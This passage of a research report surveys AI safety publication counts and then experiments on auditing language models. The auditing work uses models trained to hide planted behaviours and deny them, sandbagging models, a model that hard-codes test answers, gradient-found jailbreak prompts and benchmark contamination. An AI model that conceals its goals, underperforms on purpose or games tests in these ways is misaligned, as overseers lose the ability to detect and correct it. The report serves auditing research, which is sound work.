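Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement of about 72 per cent. The models achieved only about half of the possible agreement above that level. Another measure, which is better suited to unevenly distributed labels, gives a higher value of 0.79.

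One of the two authors then settled 131 disagreements between the models by hand and agreed with the study's labels in 96. The study's model did worse on the first pass, where the author agreed with it in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the model had kept papers it should have dropped. The check does not cover papers that both models got wrong.

ETO's procedure has a different weakness, because it relies on imperfect rules. Its staff labelled a set of articles, wrote rules that predicted those labels, and used the rules to train a classifier. ETO kept rules with at least 74 per cent precision, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule picked out were about safety. The final classifier may do better or worse than its rules, and ETO warns that it sometimes produces false positives. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model, but they call it o3-mini in one passage and o4-mini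 in another, which would make their sorting hard to repeat exactly.

### How little of it concerns real use

The share of safety papers can grow without more study of the products people use. Silva and Oduro recorded what kind of evidence each paper relied on. Among the 2,182 safety papers, 94 per cent used automated metrics, which are scores a program can compute. Only 0.8 per cent (about 17 papers in six years) drew on deployed systems, and 0.4 per cent (about 9 papers) audited a system.

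Ethics researchers did more of this work. Of 4,226 ethics papers, 4.8 per cent drew on deployed systems and 4.9 per cent reported audits, about 200 papers each. Some of those may concern credit scoring or face recognition, since the ethics class covers all kinds of AI. Silva and Oduro give no agreement figures for these particular labels, and an abstract may not mention that a study used data from a live product. But even if the true number of safety papers using deployed systems were three times the number counted, it would be about 50 out of 2,182.

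To find research on real use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, accuracy, copyright, disclosure and behavioural effects such as persuasion. Only 4 per cent of corporate papers and 6 per cent of academic papers dealt with any of these subjects. Companies published 9 papers on medicine. Universities published about six times as many (57 according to the paper's text, 53 according to its table), although they published little more than twice as many papers overall.

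These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, and only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the financial ones counted as safety research. The keywords are also rough. "Financial" would match a paper on predicting share prices, and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of agreeing with its user) would match a laboratory experiment with no real users. The 4 and 6 per cent therefore show how often researchers wrote about certain risky subjects, and the share who observed a product in use may well be smaller.

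In a separate check with more encouraging results, Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation. The models classified between 15 and 35 per cent as dealing substantially with what happens after release. The split was similar for companies and universities. The range is wide partly because both models left many papers unclassified at first.

Some parts of deployed systems had attracted almost no published research by March 2025, when the sample ends. Only four papers addressed moderation and filtering. None of the papers on behavioural effects covered addiction or attachment to chatbots. There was also little or nothing on how well other businesses protect users of the products they build on a developer's model. These businesses may have to supply the safeguards that ChatGPT or Claude users get from the developer, so a study of the developer's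 own app would not show how safe those products are.

### Companies' share of the research and of the citations

Companies devote a larger share of their published papers to safety and reliability than universities do. Strauss and colleagues put the shares at 16 per cent for companies and 12 per cent for universities, after splitting each paper among its authors' employers, so that OpenAI gets half a paper if two of four authors work there. Universities still produced more safety papers in total, about 438 to the companies' 255.

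The companies' papers concentrate on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. Research on bias comes mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute this focus to commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product risks lawsuits, and to a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. Their counts are consistent with that explanation but don't test it. The counts would be equally consistent with companies studying real use at length and keeping the results private, which is why Strauss and colleagues call for outside access to telemetry.

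Companies have much more influence than their share of papers suggests. In the full generative AI sample, they wrote 30 per cent of the papers but received 60 per cent of the citations, averaging 78 per paper compared with 22 for the universities. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. OpenAI's lead should be even larger, because the data omit about 13,000 citations of one of its best-known alignment papers.

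Company affiliation alone does not attract citations, however. In ETO's worldwide data on safety, Microsoft's articles average about 100 citations and Carnegie Mellon's about 90, while IBM's average 45. The leading laboratories have models that others want to understand, and they may publish only their strongest work. A paper can also be cited often because many researchers use its method or because many disagree with it. Still, when a few developers write the papers that others build on, they influence which questions outsiders study, including outsiders they don't fund.

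Most authors of safety papers at the big conferences do not work for those developers. In the three-conference count, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, so the three companies together contributed to at most a tenth of the safety papers counted. The share linked to specialist safety organisations and their funders is also falling, because most of the growth has come from researchers without those links. These organisations and funders had links to five of the nine safety papers in 2019 and to 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text was available.

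### Work that the counts miss

Conference counts leave out many of the most informative documents about deployed systems. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, so their count omits Anthropic's long risk reports and METR's report on the internal models of four companies. Conference counts also omit blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

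Databases also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues started from OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, and found that it contained no Anthropic papers. They had to collect papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but did not collect any from Meta's. They also left out system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model.

ETO's *Documentation* acknowledges that commercial research may never be published, or even written up, and that ETO cannot know how much of this research exists. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, which reported on ETO's findings, points out that companies would argue safety is built into their ordinary work. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it from papers. The unpublished share may also be growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply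 at Google DeepMind, which had moved closer to product development and may have been withholding papers for competitive reasons.

### What each community thinks is missing

People working on AI safety and AI ethics both say that research neglects the most important harms, but they mean different harms. Many in AI safety worry most about catastrophe. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that digital intelligence might replace humans as the "apex intelligence", and called this a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The growth in safety papers is less impressive by that standard. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72 per cent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were about deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological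 risk or methods of controlling a model that might resist. The three-conference count includes 101 papers on the same four subjects, about 4 per cent of its total. That count covers 2026, which may explain part of the difference, but the difference also suggests that labels for small topics are unreliable.

Silva and Oduro, writing from the ethics side, argue that the field defines catastrophe in a way that excludes harm Black people already suffer, and that the growing prestige of safety work draws attention away from such harm. In their sample, 11 per cent of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They add that most developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but not for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

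The figure of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Silva and Oduro's rules put most papers on social bias in the ethics class. They recognise this problem and offer a better measure, the vocabulary that authors themselves use. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures such as toxicity filters and alignment training disadvantaged people who write in African American English. A filter that wrongly blocks some users more than others is a fault in a deployed system, whether research on it is classed as safety or ethics.

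Roytburg and Miller think the split is structural and that each side has methods the other needs. Interpretability tools could help auditors find out why a system discriminates, and ethics researchers know how to involve the public in deciding which values a model should follow.

Limited access may explain why both communities find so little published work on the harms that worry them most. Studying how a chatbot's medical advice affects patients requires real users, and testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires expertise and security that few universities have. A researcher with a downloadable model and a benchmark needs neither and can finish a paper in a few months. None of the four counts recorded what access researchers had or wanted, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

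## Experiments on what access to model internals adds

Outside researchers can rarely examine the internals of the leading models, and some argue that they miss faults as a result. If they are right, investigators with access to a model's weights and activations should find more faults than those who can only ask it questions. Several groups have tested this since 2025, mostly by planting a fault in a model and recording who finds it. In most of these tests, tools that read a model's internals have added little to well-chosen questions, though the result depends heavily on how the fault got into the model.

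### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access and surveys the techniques that each kind of access allows. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models had only black-box access and some limited documentation. The paper describes what deeper access makes possible but does not measure how much it helps, because it did not compare the performance of auditors with different access.

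Their most persuasive point is about faults that an auditor looks for and does not find. If a model goes wrong on a fraction $p$ of questions of some kind, the chance that $n$ independent questions all miss the fault is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 replies without a failure, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. But if 700 million people each asked one question of the kind tested every week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 700,000 failures a week. The 95 per cent figure also assumes that the auditor's questions resemble those of real users. The test might never trigger a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase.

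Casper and colleagues suggest that access to internals could provide stronger reassurance, and give sycophancy as an example. An auditor might worry that a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals the answers they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples of even-handed replies, whereas white-box access lets them train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so cannot be pandering to them. But the classifier may also fail because it is too crude. Nor would a successful classifier prove pandering, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

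Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access makes it easier to search for inputs that cause failures. Gradients show which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad reply, so a program can work towards such a prompt instead of guessing. Some of the prompts it finds are gibberish that no person would think of trying. Outsiders could partly get around their lack of access by running this search on an open model and trying the results on closed ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Casper and colleagues add that modifying a model can improve estimates of its worst-case behaviour.

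*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for a useful audit. It argues that outputs are direct evidence of how a system will behave in practice, whatever happens inside it. It leaves open the question of when an auditor needs more access, which calls for experiments.

### How an auditing game works

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so nobody can say what share of them an investigator has found. An auditing game avoids this problem by using a fault the organisers planted. They choose a behaviour, train a model to show it, and usually also train the model to deny it. After checking that the behaviour appears and that the model rarely admits to it, they give the model to investigators who know neither the behaviour nor how the model learned it. Different investigators get different tools,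 and all submit their guesses within a time limit. A tool's value is the difference between the success rates with and without it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game of this kind with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to please the automated graders that developers use in post-training, and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques that led teams to it.

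Four teams are too few to show how much access to internals helped. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. If only one team had lacked access, and access made no difference, the single failure would still have been that team's one time in four. Teams also differ in skill, and a team that uses several techniques cannot easily tell which of them it needed.

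Human investigators cannot replay the same game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post from July 2025, describes AI agents that can take their place as often as needed. One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user. Another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating other people normally.

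Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations meant to bring out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4 that described tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method gave the model evasive replies to imitate, and the tougher one also penalised confessions. The four combinations of methods, applied to fourteen behaviours, produced 56 models.

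The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In every configuration it could chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Each configuration was run 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896 attempts.

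| What the investigator had | Control that it requires | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Sending messages and a system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat plus records of automated test conversations | The same | 30.9% |
| Chat plus prefilling, with a helper model | Writing the first words of the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat plus user sampling, with a helper model | Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
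| Chat plus text completion, with a helper model | Sending raw text without any chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Chat plus "honesty" steering | Changing the model's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role as the assistant. A model that has learned to hide something in that role may reveal it when it writes as the user. For example, the version that favoured Anthropic's researchers produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

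Five of the 12 tools used model internals: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two forms of steering. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens shows which words a model would predict if its computation stopped partway. Steering adds a pattern to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessions, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the gain was about one point. On models with the tougher training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

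These gains and losses almost cancel out, so the five tools together averaged about the same as ordinary chat. Honesty steering lowered the average considerably. The other four tools averaged roughly 39 per cent, which is better than chat but far behind the leading black-box tools. The improvement over chat was much larger in some individual cases. On one model with a hidden scepticism of AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded once in 16 runs, sparse autoencoders 8 times and activation oracles 14 times. But prefilling and text completion with the helper model each succeeded 15 times.

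The 58 per cent for text completion probably overstates how well that tool would work on a real product. It found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, which implies only about 31 per cent on those trained on conversations. A model that has just learned about its own flaw from thousands of documents tends to produce similar text when left to write freely, and a real developer is unlikely to have trained a product that way. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

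The scoring was also generous in allowing ten guesses, since nine false accusations would be a serious problem in a real audit. Every model had something to find, so AuditBench cannot measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game led by the UK AI Security Institute that did include harmless models. Investigators could not reliably tell these models from ones hiding their abilities, though further training was the best way to bring those abilities out.

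The ranking of tools can change quickly. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer tool that trains models to report behaviours they have learned, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the model's own. On the AuditBench models, an agent with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box one. The paper's figures for the older tools differ from AuditBench's own, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Still, the best tool in this comparison was one that requires access to the model's weights.

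### Why useful evidence goes to waste

An investigator can have the right evidence and still miss the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether their tools' raw output, without the agent, pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in those tests often failed to help the agent, for reasons that apply to both black-box and white-box tools.

The agent often made little use of the access it was given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill, or write the opening of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion did no better than ordinary chat until a helper model took over writing the prompts, producing 20 or 100 varied ones at a time.

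Poor evidence also drew the agent away from methods that worked. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort investigating these false admissions. When the agent read summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the target directly only about a third as often as usual.

Even relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder tool returned concepts about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy.

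AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with a particular user. A better investigator might get more out of sparse autoencoders, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of tools may matter less as agents improve. For now, giving auditors a model's activations would probably achieve little without software to filter them or time to learn to read them.

### When a model misdescribes its own reasons

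White-box tools should be most useful when a model's own account of itself is missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that in many tests of these tools, researchers never check whether they could have found the answer just by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to confidently give a false rule based on entirely different facts.

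An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to work out the rule. A second AI system then applied the proposed rule to new cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of decisions already seen, $V$ is the model's explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best accuracy achievable with that information. $I$ measures how much $W$ adds to what the investigator could already work out about the model's decision $Y$ on a new case $X$. If a truthful explanation states the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no white-box tool can improve on the explanation.

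| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
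| None, but a program that knows the form of the rule | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

As expected, asking the model for an explanation worked best when the explanation was true and was counterproductive when it was false. Gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, added roughly 3 to 5 points when the explanation was missing or false. The other white-box tools gave no reliable improvement. With only three decisions to learn from instead of ten, the best gradient tool's lead grew to about 10 points, so access to internals helped most when there were few questions.

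The program in the last row nearly matched the best white-box tool, which makes even the gradient results less impressive. It had no internal access and did not use a language model. It listed the rules of the right form that fitted the ten decisions and took a vote among them. Knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as seeing the gradients. Real auditors seldom know the form, so the program is a useful benchmark but not a practical alternative.

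Accuracy also understates what the gradients revealed, because a rule can include the right facts but have the wrong threshold. On a score that rewards naming the right facts and penalises wrong ones, relevance patching led by 16.8 points when models gave no explanation. For the most complicated rules, however, every method's accuracy was between 57 and 61 per cent, while always giving the more common answer would achieve up to 60 per cent.

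Zhong and colleagues also investigated why most of the tools failed. More than half of the variation in relevance patching's scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule. For the logit lens, that share was about 2 per cent, and almost half of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens detected that the model had read the car's colour, whether or not colour affected the decision. The proposed test for political pandering has the same weakness, because finding the user's politics in the activations would not show that the model acts on them.

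Better use of existing tools seems unlikely to change these results much. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent try 78 ways of improving the investigator over about 25 hours, and it gained only one or two points over relevance patching. All 720 models were versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with just two billion weights, and they followed artificially tidy rules. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under these easy conditions are unlikely to work in real audits. That seems reasonable, although a tool designed to detect broad concepts may be a poor fit for rules about car prices.

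### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied quirks that models already had. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had an AI agent look for unexpected replies. The agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused each one. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

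These edits supplied questions with known answers. An AI predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. In some trials it could also call a white-box tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. All three had helped investigators in earlier auditing games.

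None of the tools helped here. Karvonen and colleagues scored predictors by how often they gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Across different settings on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Karvonen and colleagues also left a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the prompts and settings overnight, without success.

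The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the new mistakes offset the improvements. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had worked. The predictor therefore had to guess the connection, as it would have from the conversation alone.

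Prompt edits had revealed causes for about $2 per investigation. A researcher could use the same method, without access to model weights, to investigate why the health chatbot treats men and women with chest pain differently.

Two features of the study limit how far this result extends. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. This ruled out experiments that suppress a pattern inside the model, which are one of the main uses of white-box access. Karvonen and colleagues also kept only behaviours whose causes they could state clearly and test by editing the prompt, so black-box methods were bound to work on them.

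Editing the prompt cannot settle the hardest questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on easier questions as a bad sign for these. There is some reason to be more hopeful. In models with planted secrets, white-box tools have been good at spotting concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, and a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested would be such a concept.

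Access to internals may also help detect bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that changing a concept inside a model often revealed substantial bias where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so a better set of prompts could have found it without access to internals.

### How planting a fault affects the search

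The contrast between planted and natural behaviour probably arises because training a model intensively on one narrow habit leaves traces of it throughout the model's activity, even when the conversation is about something else. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for instance, a model refused to reveal a secret while its activations carried strong signals of the female gender. An investigator can find a planted secret fairly easily by looking for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. But the cause of a natural mistake is often in the prompt itself, like the parameter names that misled Gemma 3, so nothing seems out of place.

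Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the performance of white-box tools depends on the way a quirk is planted. They gave small open models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If the tools measured only the strength of a quirk, they should have done about equally well on all seven versions.

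The results varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, tool and base model. In one of the more realistic methods, Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into the model's original post-training data instead of adding it afterwards. The tools often did worse on those models, and they did much worse still on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's replies.

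Deployed models get their behavior from huge and varied training sets, so games with narrowly planted faults probably overstate what current white-box tools can find. But planted faults can also overstate what black-box tools can find, as AuditBench's text completion results suggest. It isn't clear which kind of tool is overrated more.

Szablewski and colleagues did find one advantage of access to model internals. On most of their models, an investigator who read replies to unrelated questions learned almost nothing about the quirk, while white-box tools could still detect it in some versions. This could help when nobody knows which question would trigger a fault. However, their main tests compared each model with a version from before it learned the quirk, which an outside auditor would also need the developer to supply.

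### Which controls outsiders would need

AuditBench's three best "black-box" tools need more than sending inputs and reading outputs. Prefilling requires an interface that lets investigators write the start of the model's reply. User sampling and text completion require control over the formatting that tells a model who is speaking. Sheshadri and colleagues had all these controls because they worked with an open-weight model. They describe their basic chat setup, without the extra controls, as similar to what most programming interfaces offer.

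For an outsider with only that basic setup, the relevant AuditBench figure is therefore 35.5 per cent, not 58. A developer could offer the missing controls without revealing the model's weights, and on models like these they would help investigators more than most white-box tools did. The same controls can make a model produce text it otherwise wouldn't, which is a reason to give them to vetted researchers rather than to every customer.

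Companies that keep their model weights private have an interest in research suggesting that outsiders don't need access to them. AuditBench and the study of natural behaviour both came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and have Anthropic employees among their authors. But Anthropic also promotes interpretability as a way to make models safe, so weak results for interpretability tools are inconvenient for it. Both groups released their data and code for others to check. Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University also found that most white-box tools added little.

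White-box tools may be weak partly because few people have been able to develop them on the models that matter most. Sheshadri and colleagues could use sparse autoencoders on Llama only because the company Goodfire had already released some for that model. They refined their tools on 12 practice models before the main test. Karvonen and colleagues likewise relied on sparse autoencoders that Google had released for Gemma. Outsiders cannot do this work on a model whose activations they cannot see. If developers withhold access because the tools are poor, outsiders will have little chance to improve them. But access does not guarantee progress. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have always been able to study their own models, and their interpretability teams have still had to narrow their ambitions.

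## What cannot be tested without the training data

Some questions about a model would remain open even with full access to its weights and activations, because they concern the text it was trained on. The weights do not record how each passage changed them. To tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from the training data, researchers need that data, which most developers do not release.

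### What replies can reveal about the training text

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's replies alone that it was trained on a particular text. If a chatbot continues an obscure 200-word passage word for word, it almost certainly saw that passage in training. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because a model may have learned a passage but fail to recite it if the researcher used the wrong prompt or post-training discouraged long quotations. Short answers reveal even less. When a model gives the right dose of a rare drug for a child, it could have memorised the dose from a table or calculated it from the child's weight.

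Researchers who can see output probabilities can look for subtler signs that a text was in the training data, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several methods of this kind in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They used models whose training text was public, so they could check every guess. In most settings the methods were barely better than chance.

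False beliefs are also hard to trace. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for a small museum. Its training data may have included a website with the wrong year, or the model may have confused two museums or produced a plausible number. The reply would look the same in each case. An outsider could search the web for the same mistake, but a matching page might be newer than the model or written by a chatbot. Biases are even harder to trace because they rarely come from a single page. The health chatbot's different advice to men and women could come from old textbooks, patient forums or the people who rated its replies.

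New abilities raise a similar problem. If a developer announces that its model can solve a new type of logic puzzle, an outsider can change the names and numbers in the puzzles and see whether the score drops. A sharp drop suggests that the model memorised particular puzzles. If the score holds up, the model has learned something more general, but how general is unclear. The developer may have trained it on 100,000 practice puzzles of this type, in which case it might do no better than before on any other type.

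### How contamination hides in a score

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to correct for from outside. A model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, and 40 of the 100 were in its training data. If it gets 95 per cent of those 40 right, they account for 38 of its correct answers, so its score on the other 60 is

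$$\frac{80 - 0.95 \times 40}{60} = \frac{42}{60} = 70\%$$

Anyone who plans to use the model on new questions should care more about the 70 per cent than the 80. But the outsider sees only the overall score $S$, which depends on three unknown quantities:

$$S = f\,a + (1-f)\,b$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of questions the model has seen, $a$ is its accuracy on those and $b$ is its accuracy on the rest. Very different values of $b$ produce the same overall accuracy of 80 per cent.

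| Questions seen in training (invented) | Correct among those seen | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to count | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| 40 | 38 of 40 (95%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| 60 | 57 of 60 (95%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| 80 | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, and an outsider learns from a leak that 40 of the questions were in its training data. The outsider still cannot work out the model's score on the other 60, which would be 67 per cent if it got all 40 right and 83 per cent if it got 30 right. That requires knowing which questions were in the training data. A developer with the list can find in minutes that the model scored 95 per cent on the questions it had seen and 70 per cent on the rest. Even then, the developer should not attribute the whole 25-point difference to memorisation, because widely copied questions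 may also be easier.

An outsider who cannot check whether a test's questions were in the training data can write new ones. On 100 new questions, a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points, barely enough to distinguish it from 80. With 1,000 questions the margin falls to about 3 points, but writing that many is expensive, and nobody can be sure that they are as hard as the originals. The company also receives any questions sent to its model, and may train later models on them.

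### OpenAI's audit of a programming test

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit behind that decision. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the code and a description of the fault, but not the tests that will judge its fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

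The best score then rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

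Those 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the full set of 500. If none could be solved from the description, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6 per cent, not much above the best score at the time. OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable and the true maximum could be somewhat higher.

Flawed tests also make contamination easier to spot, because a model that has memorized the official answer can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had added this setting in about version 4.1.

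OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the official fix, the tests and 15 turns to draw out details. A second model graded how much each reply revealed, and the strongest cases were checked for signs that GPT-5 had leaked the answer. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a snippet of the description. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced details of both the description and the fix from the problem's ID number alone.

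These examples leave little doubt that all three models were trained on some of the problems. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, or how much contamination had raised each model's score. It found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but gave no figure. It also did not report a search of its training data, which would have given more direct evidence than its own model's replies.

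Outsiders could have done most of this work, but they could not have searched the training data for all 500 problems to find the ones that a model had seen but did not recite. The problems, tests and official fixes are public, so anyone who could pay enough engineers could have found the flawed tests. Questioning the models required paid access and, in the Claude and Gemini examples, the ability to write the start of the model's reply. The "edit_only" example would have been harder to find, because OpenAI normally shows customers only a summary of its models' reasoning.

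OpenAI now recommends a different test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. That is encouraging, but this method can detect contamination only when questioning can elicit evidence of it from the model.

### Models with public training data

Researchers can search the training text of fully open models, which come with their data, training code and intermediate versions as well as their weights. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them all on the same public text in the same order and saved 154 versions of each along the way. Researchers can therefore look up which text a model had been trained on by the time an ability appeared.

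The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has published its OLMo models on similar terms since 2024. Its OLMoTrace tool searches trillions of tokens of training text and, within seconds, finds passages that match parts of a model's reply word for word. A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

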